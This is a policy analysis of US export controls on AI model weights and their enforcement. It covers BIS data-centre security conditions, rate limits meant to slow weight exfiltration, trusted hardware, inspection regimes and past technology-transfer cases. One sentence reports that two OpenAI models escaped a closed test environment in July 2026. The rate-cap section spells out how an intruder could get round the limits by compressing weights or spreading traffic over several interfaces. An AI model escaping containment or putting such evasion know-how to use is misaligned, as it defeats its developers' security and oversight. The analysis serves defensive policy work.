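With a monitoring budget of $100 million, the government fails in year 3. An export control that doubled the cost for everyone it targeted would postpone the failure to year 4. Cheaper monitoring, such as a system with a fixed cost of $40 million plus $500,000 per actor, would also postpone it to year 4. Both together would postpone it to year 5.

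Critics can cite Sytsma's finding that a control may weaken even if policy never changes, because a fixed set of rules and inspectors faces more would-be violators every year. He also finds that tools such as export controls chiefly affect actors for whom the ability is worth only slightly more than it costs. A doubled price might discourage a criminal group, but it would not discourage a major power that values the ability at many times the price.

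Other results help the defenders. According to Sytsma, a control fails only if three conditions hold at once, and governments can influence two of them, so failure isn't inevitable. Export controls can also buy time, which is all the delay argument requires, but he doubts they can contain a capability permanently.

The gradual fall in cost describes independent development better than theft. A public leak of the weights would cut the cost in a single day from the price of a training run to the price of a few chips, like jumping from year 0 past year 4 in the table. Because protecting the weights prevents that jump, it is worth more in this model than a small rise in the price of training would suggest.

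### Making use of the delay

Sytsma recommends using the time to build defences and to control whatever else an attacker needs to cause harm. Those inputs may stay scarce after the models have become common. A would-be poisoner with a capable model, for instance, still needs chemicals and somewhere to work with them. Sytsma argues that in the long run governments will achieve more by controlling such inputs than by controlling models.

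*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) values delay by comparing the open release of a model with controlled access. If an adversary would obtain the ability anyway at an average rate of λ per year, and future harm is discounted at an annual rate of ρ, the adversary causes a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the harm it would have caused with the model from the start. If obtaining the ability takes eight months on average, λ is 1.5. With ρ at 0.1, the share is 94 per cent, so withholding the model prevents only 6 per cent of the harm.

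The result depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. If the harm matters mostly in the first year or so (ρ = 1), the same eight-month delay prevents 40 per cent of it. This might be realistic for cyber attacks if software companies used the time to find and repair the flaws the model could exploit. A lasting ability, such as knowing how to make a pathogen, would be closer to the 6 per cent case.

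Controlled access also has a drawback in the model, because defenders have to wait. The sooner an adversary would get the ability anyway, the stronger the case for releasing the AI model to everyone. That supports critics of secrecy, especially where rivals catch up within months, as Chinese developers have on some tests. But it applies less directly to ECCN 4E091, which left defenders free to use a model through an API. A hospital in Brazil could have used a closed model to check its software for flaws on the day the model went on sale, without holding a copy of the weights.

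## Whether security rules for data centres can keep weights in place

A hospital in Brazil that uses a closed model through an API gets its answers from a copy of the weights in some data centre. Under the 2025 rule, that data centre could have been in Brazil if it met host-security conditions, the measures a site must have before it may store controlled weights. If such conditions work, American companies can serve foreign customers from nearby without making the weights much easier to steal.

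BIS put the conditions in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR, its guidelines for validated end users (VEUs). VEUs were cloud companies that could import AI chips for approved data centres without a separate licence for each shipment, because BIS had vetted them in advance. Of the guidelines' 19 paragraphs, the four that matter most for weights are paragraph 8, on where a VEU may store them, and paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, on security.

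No host ever had to meet the security conditions, because BIS gave up enforcing the rule eight months before the conditions were due to apply. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS removed both the data-centre authorisation and the control on weights in November 2026. The conditions therefore have no track record, and any judgement of them rests on their design and on experience with similar measures.

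### Permitted sites and License Exception AIA

Under paragraph 8, as AGORA reproduces it, a VEU could keep covered weights at sites in the United States and the eighteen other listed countries. It could also use sites elsewhere, except in Macau and the embargoed countries, if a company from a listed country owned or operated the site and the site complied with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. BIS wrote this as one long sentence, which leaves some doubt about whether the security requirement also applied to sites in the listed countries.

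When exporting weights, companies from the listed countries could use License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) only if the weights would be stored at a site that complied with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, wherever that site was. An American company using the exception to send weights to its own data centre in Frankfurt therefore had to meet the same conditions as it would in São Paulo.

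Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the exporter had to ensure that the data centre met the security rules before using the licence exception. A developer that wanted to place its model in another company's data centre would have had to check that the company's guards, networks and staff vetting were adequate.

The exception was open to sites that BIS had never approved, and it applied only three of the nineteen paragraphs. Two data centres with the same security measures could therefore have differed in whether BIS had approved them and in how many of the paragraphs applied to them.

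| | Site run by a VEU | Unapproved site using License Exception AIA |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside attestation, available to BIS | Yes | Yes |
| Check for Chinese or other hostile ownership and influence | Yes | No |
| Duty to tell BIS if the company fails to meet a condition | Yes | No |
| Duty under the guidelines to cooperate with BIS audits of the site | Yes | No |
| Approved status that BIS could revoke | Yes | No |

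The exception required that the weights "will be stored in a facility that complies", but its text doesn't cover what would happen if the facility's security later got worse. If an unapproved site fell short after the transfer, the exporter might have argued that it had done enough because the site complied on the day of the transfer.

### Guards, storage devices and staff

Paragraph 14 built on FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services for its agencies. A host had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level for unclassified data, and nine further controls from a National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue. These included a permanently staffed security centre and tests in which hired intruders try to get into the building. The host also had to treat weights and secret techniques for training advanced models as information whose loss would do severe damage.

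BIS prohibited windows in server areas and required either roving guards around the clock or intrusion sensors with a response time of 15 minutes. Hosts also had to follow parts of the Defense Department's standard for rooms that hold intelligence material. A burglar could pull a drive out of a rack in less than 15 minutes, but FedRAMP High requires stored data to be encrypted, so the drive would be of little use without the key.

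An accredited outside assessor had to attest each year that the site met these requirements, and the host had to make the attestation available to BIS. BIS accepted only assessors that had already taken a cloud provider through FedRAMP High certification.

Paragraph 15, on computer security, required weights to be kept on devices that no other organisation used. Cloud companies ordinarily save money by putting several customers on the same equipment, and a flaw in the software that separates them can let one customer read another's data. Hosts also had to log how people used the model, including through outside companies' APIs and fine-tuning services. Logs help to detect a theft and identify the culprit, but they don't stop it.

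Paragraph 18, on staff, required a host to screen anyone who could enter the data centre unescorted against American sanctions lists. The host was supposed to exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country, or for anyone on the Entity List. Former employees of other companies based in those countries needed extra vetting of their continuing ties. The test was employment history, not citizenship, so a Chinese citizen who had only ever worked in California would have passed it.

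These exclusions protect better against physical theft than against remote copying, because an administrator can log in from another city and copy a file without entering the building. Paragraph 18 required a plan for vetting people with access only to the computer systems, but did not specify who should fail the vetting. It did require every host to run a programme to detect insider threats, which would have covered remote staff as well.

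### The six-month test

The most original condition in paragraph 15 used the size of the weights to slow theft even after an intruder had got in.

A host had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and work out how much outgoing data each one needed. It then had to monitor that flow and cap it at the necessary rate. If someone could still extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the host had to restrict the interface to "a narrow, well-defined API" and review and secure that API against extraction.

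At about 63 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take six months (about 15.8 million seconds) to send. For illustration, the table applies the same arithmetic to four interfaces at assumed rates. It uses four bytes per token and, for the chat service, 50 tokens a second per user.

| Interface | Outgoing rate | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Text console for an administrator | 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years |
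| Chat service with 300 simultaneous users | 60 kilobytes a second | 6.3 months |
| Service sending a million tokens a second | 4 megabytes a second | 2.9 days |
| Link of 1 gigabit a second between data centres | 125 megabytes a second | 2.2 hours |

A cap works very well for the console, because an intruder who hijacked it would need years to send out the weights. It does little to protect the service that sends a million tokens a second, about sixty times the threshold. BIS did not require that service to slow down, because the cap depends on what the service legitimately needs. Any large commercial model would be in the same position, so its main protection would be the review of the interface.

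A model's answers don't normally contain its weights, so an intruder would have to take over the software behind the interface and make it send pieces of the weights disguised as answers. A narrow API makes this harder because it accepts and returns text and has no command for reading files. But if the reviewers miss a flaw, the rate limit alone delays the thief by only a few days. Even a perfect review wouldn't prevent distillation, which uses the model's ordinary answers.

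The link between data centres is less of a problem than it looks, because a host that only serves customers can keep its outgoing connections slow. It needs a fast connection to receive new versions of the model, but it would need an equally fast outgoing one only if it passed copies on to other sites.

BIS left gaps in the test that a careful inspector would have had to fill. It didn't specify the precision at which the host should measure the weights. For a model of Kimi K3's size stored at 16 bits per parameter, the test allowed a rate of 355 kilobytes a second. A thief who compressed the weights to four bits could send them out at that rate in about six and a half weeks. The test also applied to each interface separately. An intruder who controlled ten interfaces that each passed the test at 60 kilobytes a second could send out a terabyte in 19 days.

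A six-month delay is meaningful because public models are only about eight months behind closed ones. A thief who took the full six months to steal a closed model's weights would gain a lead of only about two months over public models.

### Limits that developers have adopted

Developers began to use the same idea without a legal requirement. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had started limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. This was one of more than a hundred security controls in the ASL-3 safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is the third level of protection on the company's own scale. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected eventually to set them low enough that even someone who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It also required two people to approve access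 to the weights, a safeguard that the text of paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 does not include.

OpenAI took a stricter approach and barred its systems from connecting to the internet without express approval, the Financial Times reported in July 2025.

Suppose a service normally sends 4 megabytes a second and has a cap of 5. A thief with a full gigabit connection could copy a one-terabyte file in about two hours, but this would raise the traffic about thirtyfold, and the system could block it automatically. To stay within the cap, the thief would have to use only the spare megabyte a second. The copy would then take more than eleven days, giving the security team more time to notice.

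These reports are good evidence that such limits are practical for companies with very large services, but weaker evidence that the limits would stop a theft. Neither company has published its limits or an outside test of them, and Anthropic designed its ASL-3 safeguards mainly against non-state attackers. The escape of two OpenAI models from a closed test environment in July 2026 also shows that a company can be wrong about which outside connections its systems have.

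### Encrypted weights on protected hardware

Encryption protects weights stored on a drive, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before using them. Someone with full control of the server can then copy them from memory. Hardware makers have tried to prevent this with trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

A developer could run its model in someone else's data centre by sending the weights in encrypted form and keeping the key. Before the model starts, the data centre's chip produces a report on its own identity and the software it is running, and signs the report with a private key stored inside the chip. The developer checks the signature and releases the decryption key only to a genuine chip running approved software. The host's administrators can then run the model, but if they copy the file they get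 only the encrypted version.

The arrangement depends on the chip's private key staying secret. If an attacker extracts it, a fake chip can sign a convincing report and receive the decryption key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the same weakness in proposals for chips that prove their location. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of protected evaluation on Nvidia chips to be available soon, but warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

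Later research supported the warning. In October 2025 academics from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on the traffic between its processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys, including the kind Intel processors use to sign reports about themselves. This matters for AI chips too, because their protection normally relies on the processor next to them.

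Protected hardware is therefore more useful against a remote hacker or a curious administrator than against whoever controls the building. The reverse is true of guards and cameras, so the two work well together. BIS required hosts to detect and resist tampering, but its specific rules for weights did not mention encryption while a model is running. A future version could fairly easily require it at sites whose chips already support it.

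Scher and Thiergart describe a tougher design that puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They forecast that a project with serious backing could design and test one version in less than two years, and that this version could then be fitted to existing chips. Most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research.

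They also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, enough for text answers. This is meant to stop a government from secretly combining many small groups for a large training run, but it would also slow a thief. If twenty groups shared the service that sends a million tokens a second, each would send 200 kilobytes a second. An intruder who controlled only one group would need 58 days to send a terabyte, compared with 2.9 days through the whole service. If the limit is built into the equipment, the intruder can't raise it by changing the software.

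Location checks would be less useful for controlling weights than for controlling chips. BIS asked some VEU applicants to show that they could tell whether chips had left an approved country, for instance by timing the chips' replies to nearby secure servers. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less shows that the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. But a chip in Frankfurt could pass this check while someone sent a copy of the weights to another continent. Location checks would help control weights only if the weights could not run on unchecked chips.

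### Who would inspect

A stock-take can't reveal that someone has copied a file, so an inspector has to examine the measures that are supposed to prevent copying. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares seven American regimes for enforcing security standards in other industries and sketches three possible ones for AI developers.

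| Regime | Who checks | How they check | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 rule, for VEUs | Outside assessor; BIS may review records and sites | Yearly attestation | Loss of status, refusal of chips or licences, other legal penalties |
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Audits, inspections, government penetration tests, quarterly risk reports | Corrective plans, graduated penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure |
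| Authorisation for federal use | Outside assessor | Periodic audits, regular vulnerability scans | Corrective plans, suspension or loss of authorisation |
| Industry certification | Outside assessor and an industry committee | Periodic audits, regular vulnerability scans | Corrective plans, suspension or loss of certification, public disclosure |

The 2025 rule most resembles authorisation for federal use, from which it borrowed the FedRAMP baseline and the assessors. Mitch and colleagues rate that approach medium for both security and likely compliance, and government-enforced standards high for both. These are the researchers' judgements about regimes that don't yet exist, so they are best read as a ranking. The ratings differ mainly because a developer can avoid federal authorisation by not selling to the government. A company that wanted to send covered weights abroad could not avoid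 the 2025 rule that way, so the rule probably ranks somewhat above federal authorisation on compliance.

The rule was weaker on checking compliance. An attestation shows that an assessor examined a site during a certain period and found that its controls met the standard, but someone could still have copied the weights, or the controls could have stopped working a month later. Assessors also rely on samples. If five of 500 staff accounts have access they shouldn't have, an assessor who examines 25 accounts at random has a 77 per cent chance of missing all five.

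A fault that appeared the week after a yearly assessment could also last almost twelve months before an assessor looked again. FedRAMP has moved towards more frequent reporting. Its *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require cloud providers to report every three months on, among other things, changes to their certification data. These reports are more frequent than a yearly attestation but less independent, because the providers write them themselves.

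VEUs also had to report to BIS twice a year. The reports listed chips and, for some companies, customers, but did not have to list the sites that held weights. BIS could inspect a VEU's facilities, but it might not have known which to visit first.

Other industries test their defences more directly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stages mock attacks on American nuclear power plants at least once every three years. The closest equivalent for weights would be for government testers to try to extract a large file of random numbers placed on a host's protected system. This would test the outgoing limits, the alarms and the staff together, and the host would lose nothing if the testers succeeded. Only the strictest of RAND's three regimes includes government penetration tests.

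Security rules can become unenforceable if their legal authority lapses. In July 2023 Congress let the law behind the federal security programme for high-risk chemical facilities expire, and government inspectors lost their power to enforce the programme. RAND's government-enforced model would also need new legislation. BIS could write its data-centre conditions without a new law because it attached them to exports, but a later administration could also drop them without one.

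The choice of penalties affects whether hosts take a regime seriously. Revoking a large cloud company's status could disrupt customers in dozens of countries, so BIS would have been reluctant to do it over an incomplete log or a late background check. If the company knew this, the threat would do much less to deter minor faults. Corrective plans and graduated fines would let an inspector act before a problem became serious. RAND includes corrective plans in all three of its regimes, while paragraph 19 of the BIS guidelines lists only revocation, refusals and unspecified "other penalties".

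Inspectors could also learn from employees. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim about AI, and note that these methods have strong precedent. An engineer knows whether colleagues routinely switch off the rate limit to get their work done, but an assessor with a checklist may never find out. The 2025 guidelines did not protect employees who reported such practices.

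### Weights stored in the United States

The conditions almost certainly didn't cover a developer's own copy in the United States. BIS's stated aim, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, was that the weights of the most advanced American models be "stored outside the United States only under stringent security conditions". A developer that moved its weights from Oregon to Virginia needed no licence, so it didn't need the exception or have to meet its conditions.

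Paragraph 14 seems to cover only data centres abroad, because the programme existed to approve sites that would receive exports, and an American site needs no approval to receive American chips. Paragraph 1 also asks applicants for a plan to operate securely in countries outside the listed group. Paragraph 14 could be read more widely, since it refers to "the VEU's datacenters" without saying that they must be abroad, and an American cloud company could be a VEU. Even under that reading, a developer with no VEU status and no copies of its weights abroad would have had no duties.

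American sites might have benefited anyway, because a company that builds a secure system for Frankfurt may find it cheaper to use the same design everywhere, but the rule gave it no other reason to do so. Suppose a developer has one copy at home and one abroad, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. The chance of losing at least one is 9.75 per cent. If strict conditions cut the foreign site's risk to 1 per cent, the total falls to 5.95 per cent, and most of the remaining risk is at home.

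### States and insiders

FedRAMP High is a security baseline for unclassified data. The US government keeps military and intelligence secrets on separate systems with stricter rules, so it doesn't rely on this baseline to stop the best foreign spies. BIS asked for more than the baseline, but a site that met every condition would still have fallen short of what RAND considers necessary against the most capable states. It would, though, have been hard for criminals and many ordinary intelligence operations to breach.

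The conditions also did little about the risk that a host country's government would send officials into the data centre. Paragraph 14 required procedures to prevent the seizure of chips but did not mention weights. An operator could encrypt the weights with a key held in the United States and withdraw the key at the first sign of a seizure. That works if the operator has enough warning and the government hasn't already tampered with the hardware.

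BIS could have reduced this danger through diplomacy. A company from outside the listed countries could become a VEU only if its government had reached an arrangement with the United States. License Exception AIA had no such requirement, so a company using it could have stored covered weights in a country that had made no commitments to the United States.

The conditions look better against insiders. Reports of Linwei Ding's case don't suggest that screening for past employers would have kept Google from hiring him. But an employee trying to send out a terabyte of weights, rather than documents like Ding's, would run into the rate limits and leave a record in the logs. The administrator who sets the limits and maintains the logs is the employee most able to get around both, but would need an accomplice if every change to them required a second person's approval.

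## How other controls on electronic technology transfers have been enforced

Security rules can make weights harder to copy, but the government also has to detect violations. It has long faced this problem with other technology. American companies need licences to send many kinds of drawings, software and technical data abroad, even by email. Lawyers use the term "intangible technology transfer" for controlled know-how, data or software that leaves the country electronically or by word of mouth, with no physical shipment for customs officers to inspect.

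### How authorities learn of a transfer

Companies report some violations themselves, because the government treats them more leniently if they do. In 2021, the Justice Department's National Security Division had a policy of presuming that it would not prosecute a company that voluntarily disclosed a wilful violation. If there were no aggravating factors, the company would pay the division no more than it had gained from the illegal conduct.

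This bargain depends on the company's fear of getting caught. Suppose a company discovers that an illegal transfer earned it $10 million. It can disclose the transfer and give up the $10 million, or keep quiet and pay $30 million if the government finds out. Keeping quiet costs less on average if the chance of discovery is below one in three. A copied file is harder to discover than a missing crate, so the bargain is weaker for electronic transfers. Executives may still prefer to disclose, because a colleague could report them and they could go to prison for a cover-up.

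The EAR also require exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years. Investigators can demand these records, and losing them is a separate violation that is often easier to prove than an illegal export.

Britain inspects licence holders more routinely than the United States does. Officials from its Export Control Joint Unit visit companies that use open licences, which allow many transfers without a separate application for each, and check the companies' records against the licence terms. BIS more often orders audits after a company has broken the rules. European Union law requires companies with similarly broad "global" licences to run an internal compliance programme, unless the national authority considers one unnecessary. The law leaves inspection to the member states.

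Inspection visits like Britain's would suit a control on model weights, because an inspector would have only a few companies to visit. But an inspector who compares records with licences will mostly find honest mistakes, since an employee who secretly sends a model abroad won't record the transfer.

Deemed exports are even harder to detect, because a foreign national may only need to look at a colleague's screen. The GAO reviewed the system in 2002 and found that the Commerce Department had approved 822 deemed-export licence applications in fiscal year 2001 and rejected three. The department had also screened thousands of visa applications from abroad and picked out 160 cases to follow up, but it couldn't readily track what became of them. It did not screen people already in the United States who applied to change their visa status. Almost all the licences came with security conditions, but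 senior officials told the GAO that their staff did not regularly visit companies to check that the conditions were being met.

The GAO called for improvements again in 2011. BIS avoided much of this problem in the 2025 weight control by exempting permanent employees of companies from the listed countries.

### What BIS can afford to check

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) attribute many of BIS's difficulties to a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but they don't expect even that to be enough. They recommend that exporters and independent auditors do much of the checking, although BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors.

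Avellar and Grunewald wrote about chips, and their best methods don't work for weights. They rate three of their ten methods as highly effective: visiting a data centre to check which chips are there, asking a customer at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, and timing a chip's replies to estimate its location. Unlike with a chip, a customer can return a file and still keep a copy. Checks on customers' identities, which they rate as medium, and reviews of export documents, which they rate as low, would still be useful for weights.

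BIS therefore depends heavily on others to notice violations. Auditors, whistleblowers, company lawyers, a customer and a university administrator noticed the violations in four well-documented cases.

### SAP's downloads and Cadence's design tools

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products*, the German business software company SAP and its foreign partners released American software, upgrades or patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017. Most of the downloads went to 14 companies that SAP's partners knew were Iranian-controlled fronts. SAP's cloud businesses also let about 2,360 people in Iran use services based in the United States.

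SAP could have found this out much earlier. A computer's internet address usually shows which country it is in, but four internal audits between 2006 and 2014 found that SAP was not checking customers' addresses. OFAC (2021), the Treasury Department office that enforces sanctions, says the executive board learned of the problem in 2010, but the company did not begin screening addresses until 2015. Between 2011 and 2016, SAP also received whistleblower reports about sales to Iranian front companies. It failed to investigate these reports adequately and later found them to be true.

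SAP eventually disclosed the violations to three government agencies and cooperated with prosecutors for three years. In April 2021 it agreed to pay more than $8 million in combined penalties and to conduct internal audits for three years, with reports to BIS. The Justice Department agreed not to prosecute. As part of the settlement, SAP gave up $5.14 million it had gained from the violations. It had also spent more than $27 million to improve its compliance.

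OFAC and the Justice Department counted SAP's violations very differently. OFAC charged SAP with 190 violations: 13 sales of software licences, 169 sales of maintenance and updates, and eight sales of cloud subscriptions. Its count covered a shorter period than the Justice Department's, and one sale could lead to many downloads. The number of charges in a case is therefore a poor measure of how much technology left the country.

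Cadence Design Systems, a California company, makes tools for designing chips. In February 2015 the Commerce Department added China's National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List because the university was using American parts in supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons work. Cadence's export control officer emailed staff the same day to say that sales to the university would require a licence.

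Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university but called it Central South CAD Center. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the head of sales in China warned colleagues in May 2015 to use that name in English because "the subject [was] too sensitive". Cadence's database listed the customer's address as 54 Beiya Road, which did not exist, but the university's campus had a 54 Deya Road.

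The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 unlicensed sales and loans between 2015 and 2020, worth about $45.3 million. Only some of the items were intangible.

| What Cadence supplied | Transactions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 10 | $22.0 million |
| Design software, sold | 17 | $2.6 million |
| Chip design technology, sold | 7 | $10.8 million |
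| Hardware and related software, lent | 22 | $9.9 million |

University staff downloaded software and technology from Cadence's websites, while Cadence employees installed hardware on the campus. A company that supplied only files would not have needed to visit, and fewer of its employees would have learned who the customer was.

In September 2020 Cadence's American lawyers introduced stricter checks in response to a change in the EAR, discovered the links to the university and stopped the sales. But Cadence let Phytium, a Chinese company closely connected to the university, take over the contracts, and transferred software and technology to it until February 2021. That month the Commerce Department subpoenaed Cadence's records on certain Chinese customers, according to *Top US Chip Design Software Maker Fined $140 Mil*. The Justice Department sent its own subpoena in November 2023.

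Cadence agreed to plead guilty in July 2025. The criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million and the civil penalties to more than $95 million, but each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) puts the net total at more than $140.6 million, about 3.1 times the value of the sales and loans. Prosecutors held it against Cadence that the company had not voluntarily disclosed the violations.

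A penalty that large should worry a company's directors, but Cadence's sales staff in China were earning commissions and would not have to pay it. Some of them hid the university's identity from Cadence's compliance staff. A developer that sold copies of its model through a foreign subsidiary could have the same problem, even if its executives wanted to obey the law. It could reduce the risk by denying sales staff access to the weights.

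Cadence could also rely on software keys, a safeguard that developers of AI models usually lack. Because of gaps in its systems, three other companies, including China's Huawei and SMIC, could still download its software after the Commerce Department put them on the Entity List. Most of those downloads were locked, and Cadence did not supply the keys. Ordinary weights need no key, so a mistaken download would give the recipient a working model.

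### 3D Systems' drawings and John Roth's research

3D Systems, a 3D printing company in South Carolina, owned a business called Quickparts that made parts to order. Customers sent in designs, and American staff emailed some to an office in Guangzhou to get prices from Chinese manufacturers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to 3D Systems Corporation* lists six occasions between October 2015 and February 2018 when those emails contained controlled designs for spacecraft or military electronics.

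3D Systems also exported drawings without anyone choosing to send them abroad. A server in Germany automatically copied every Quickparts employee's mailbox, including attachments, and BIS charged the company with four unlicensed exports to Germany. An AI developer could make the same mistake by automatically backing up its model weights to a server abroad.

A defence contractor came forward after noticing that a price quotation was for parts to be made in Asia. John Sonderman, director of export enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the case against the 3D printing company would not have been possible without the contractor's report (*BIS Imposes $2.77 Million Penalty On 3d Printing Company*, 2023). In November 2015 a customer, probably the same contractor, told Quickparts that it had informed the government.

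BIS contacted 3D Systems in April 2017, nearly 17 months later, and sent a warning letter the next day. The company emailed controlled designs to China again in February 2018. It disclosed violations to BIS only after receiving subpoenas.

3D Systems settled with three departments in February 2023. It agreed to pay BIS $2,777,570, according to the order (the press release gives $2,777,750). That penalty also covered eight unlicensed shipments of metal powder and the company's failure to keep records. BIS required two outside audits and imposed a three-year export ban, which it suspended as long as the company obeyed the rules.

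The U.S. Department of State (2023), which enforces separate rules on military technology, imposed the largest penalty, $20 million, but suspended half of it. The violations included giving technical data to foreign employees. In the third settlement, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *3D Printing Company to Pay Up to $4.54 Million* (2023), the company agreed to pay $2.27 million in restitution over government contracts. It would owe the same amount again only if it failed to pay enough to the other two departments.

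John Roth, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for transfers on a much smaller scale. He was working on an Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The State Department's rules on military technology prohibited him from sharing the project's technical data with foreigners without a licence. But Roth let a Chinese graduate student work with the data and test equipment, and an Iranian student also had access to the equipment.

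The university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, discovered this in May 2006, when Roth asked her to seek a licence for the Iranian student. She learned from him that the Chinese student had already been working on the project for a year. According to the *Government's Trial Brief* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, she emailed Roth a warning not to disclose anything about the project on an upcoming trip to China. He still took a project report on paper, more reports on a flash drive and a military research proposal on his laptop. While there, he had the Chinese student email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account.

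Customs officers in Detroit inspected Roth on his return and found the paper report and a copy of Witherspoon's warning. The FBI and the Air Force began a joint investigation the same month, according to Kidwell's *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*.

A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 on one count of conspiracy, fifteen counts of illegal export and one of wire fraud. In July 2009 a judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Kidwell describes the conviction as the first for a deemed export.

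Roth appealed, arguing that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data was on the government's list of military items. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit held that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, which made the warnings he had ignored powerful evidence. The court also upheld his convictions for taking the electronic files to China, although nobody opened the ones on the flash drive or laptop while they were there. By the same reasoning, someone who carried controlled weights abroad on a drive could be guilty even if they never ran the model.

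### Slow penalties and unseen violations

The government took about four years from the first violation to sentence Roth, eight to penalise 3D Systems, almost ten to penalise Cadence and more than eleven to penalise SAP. Public models are only about eight months behind closed ones, so penalties this slow would come long after a copied model had stopped being worth keeping secret. They couldn't restore the lost lead, though they might deter other companies.

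Penalties are also weak evidence of how many companies comply. Suppose the government punishes ten exporters in a year. If it catches half of all violators, there were 20, but if it catches one in fifty, there were 500. The compliance rate also depends on the total number of exporters, since 500 violators would be half of 1,000 exporters but 0.5 per cent of 100,000. Nobody knows the detection rate for electronic transfers, so a long list of penalties could reflect widespread violations or vigorous enforcement.

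These four cases may also have been unusually easy to detect. They all lasted at least a year and left emails, contracts or download records that many people could see. Two employees who copied a model once and told nobody else would leave much less for a customer or compliance officer to notice.

### The failure to contain encryption

Encryption software is a better precedent for critics of weight controls. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as military equipment and required a State Department licence to export it. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad.

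Customs investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported PGP. In January 1996 prosecutors dropped the case without charging him or explaining why. They would have had trouble proving that he had exported the program himself, and a conviction would not have removed the copies people already had.

Supporters of PGP also exploited a gap in the rules, which did not restrict printed books. MIT Press published the program's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a newer version's code and turned it back into working software. Nobody could do this with a large AI model. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters took up one printed character and each page held 3,000 characters, the book would have more than 900 million pages.

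Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had invented. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled 2–1 that the licensing system unlawfully restrained such speech. The full court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on whether the original controls were constitutional.

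Bernstein's argument would be harder to make for model weights. The panel emphasised that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but nobody reads billions of weights to learn a colleague's ideas. The 2025 control also left developers free to publish their weights, so it did not stop them from using weights to communicate with the public.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls, let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review. Programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government. American software companies had complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. Some restrictions remained, including those on exports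 to embargoed countries.

The government failed to keep encryption from spreading, but many companies obeyed the controls. For years, Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold Americans a version with 128-bit encryption keys but supplied most foreign customers with a much weaker 40-bit version because the law required it. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that a French researcher found one in eight days in 1995 by trying them on ordinary computers.

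Encryption is therefore good evidence for the escape claim but counts against the compliance claim. The controls also delayed the spread of strong encryption in commercial products, even though anyone determined to get it could download PGP. The controls became unsustainable because foreign programmers could write equally good software, whereas a large AI model is much harder to recreate.

### Rules on intrusion software

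A later control caused problems because it covered too many honest people. In 2013, the Wassenaar members agreed to control tools for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a device's defences to extract data or take control of it. The members wanted to restrict companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, but they also controlled the technology needed to develop intrusion software.

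BIS proposed its version of the Wassenaar spyware control in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. Security researchers use much the same knowledge as spyware companies. A researcher in California who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to explain it to the company. BIS did not adopt the proposal, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted work on disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. BIS introduced a narrower control in 2021, with a licence exception for most legitimate security work. The control took effect in March 2022.

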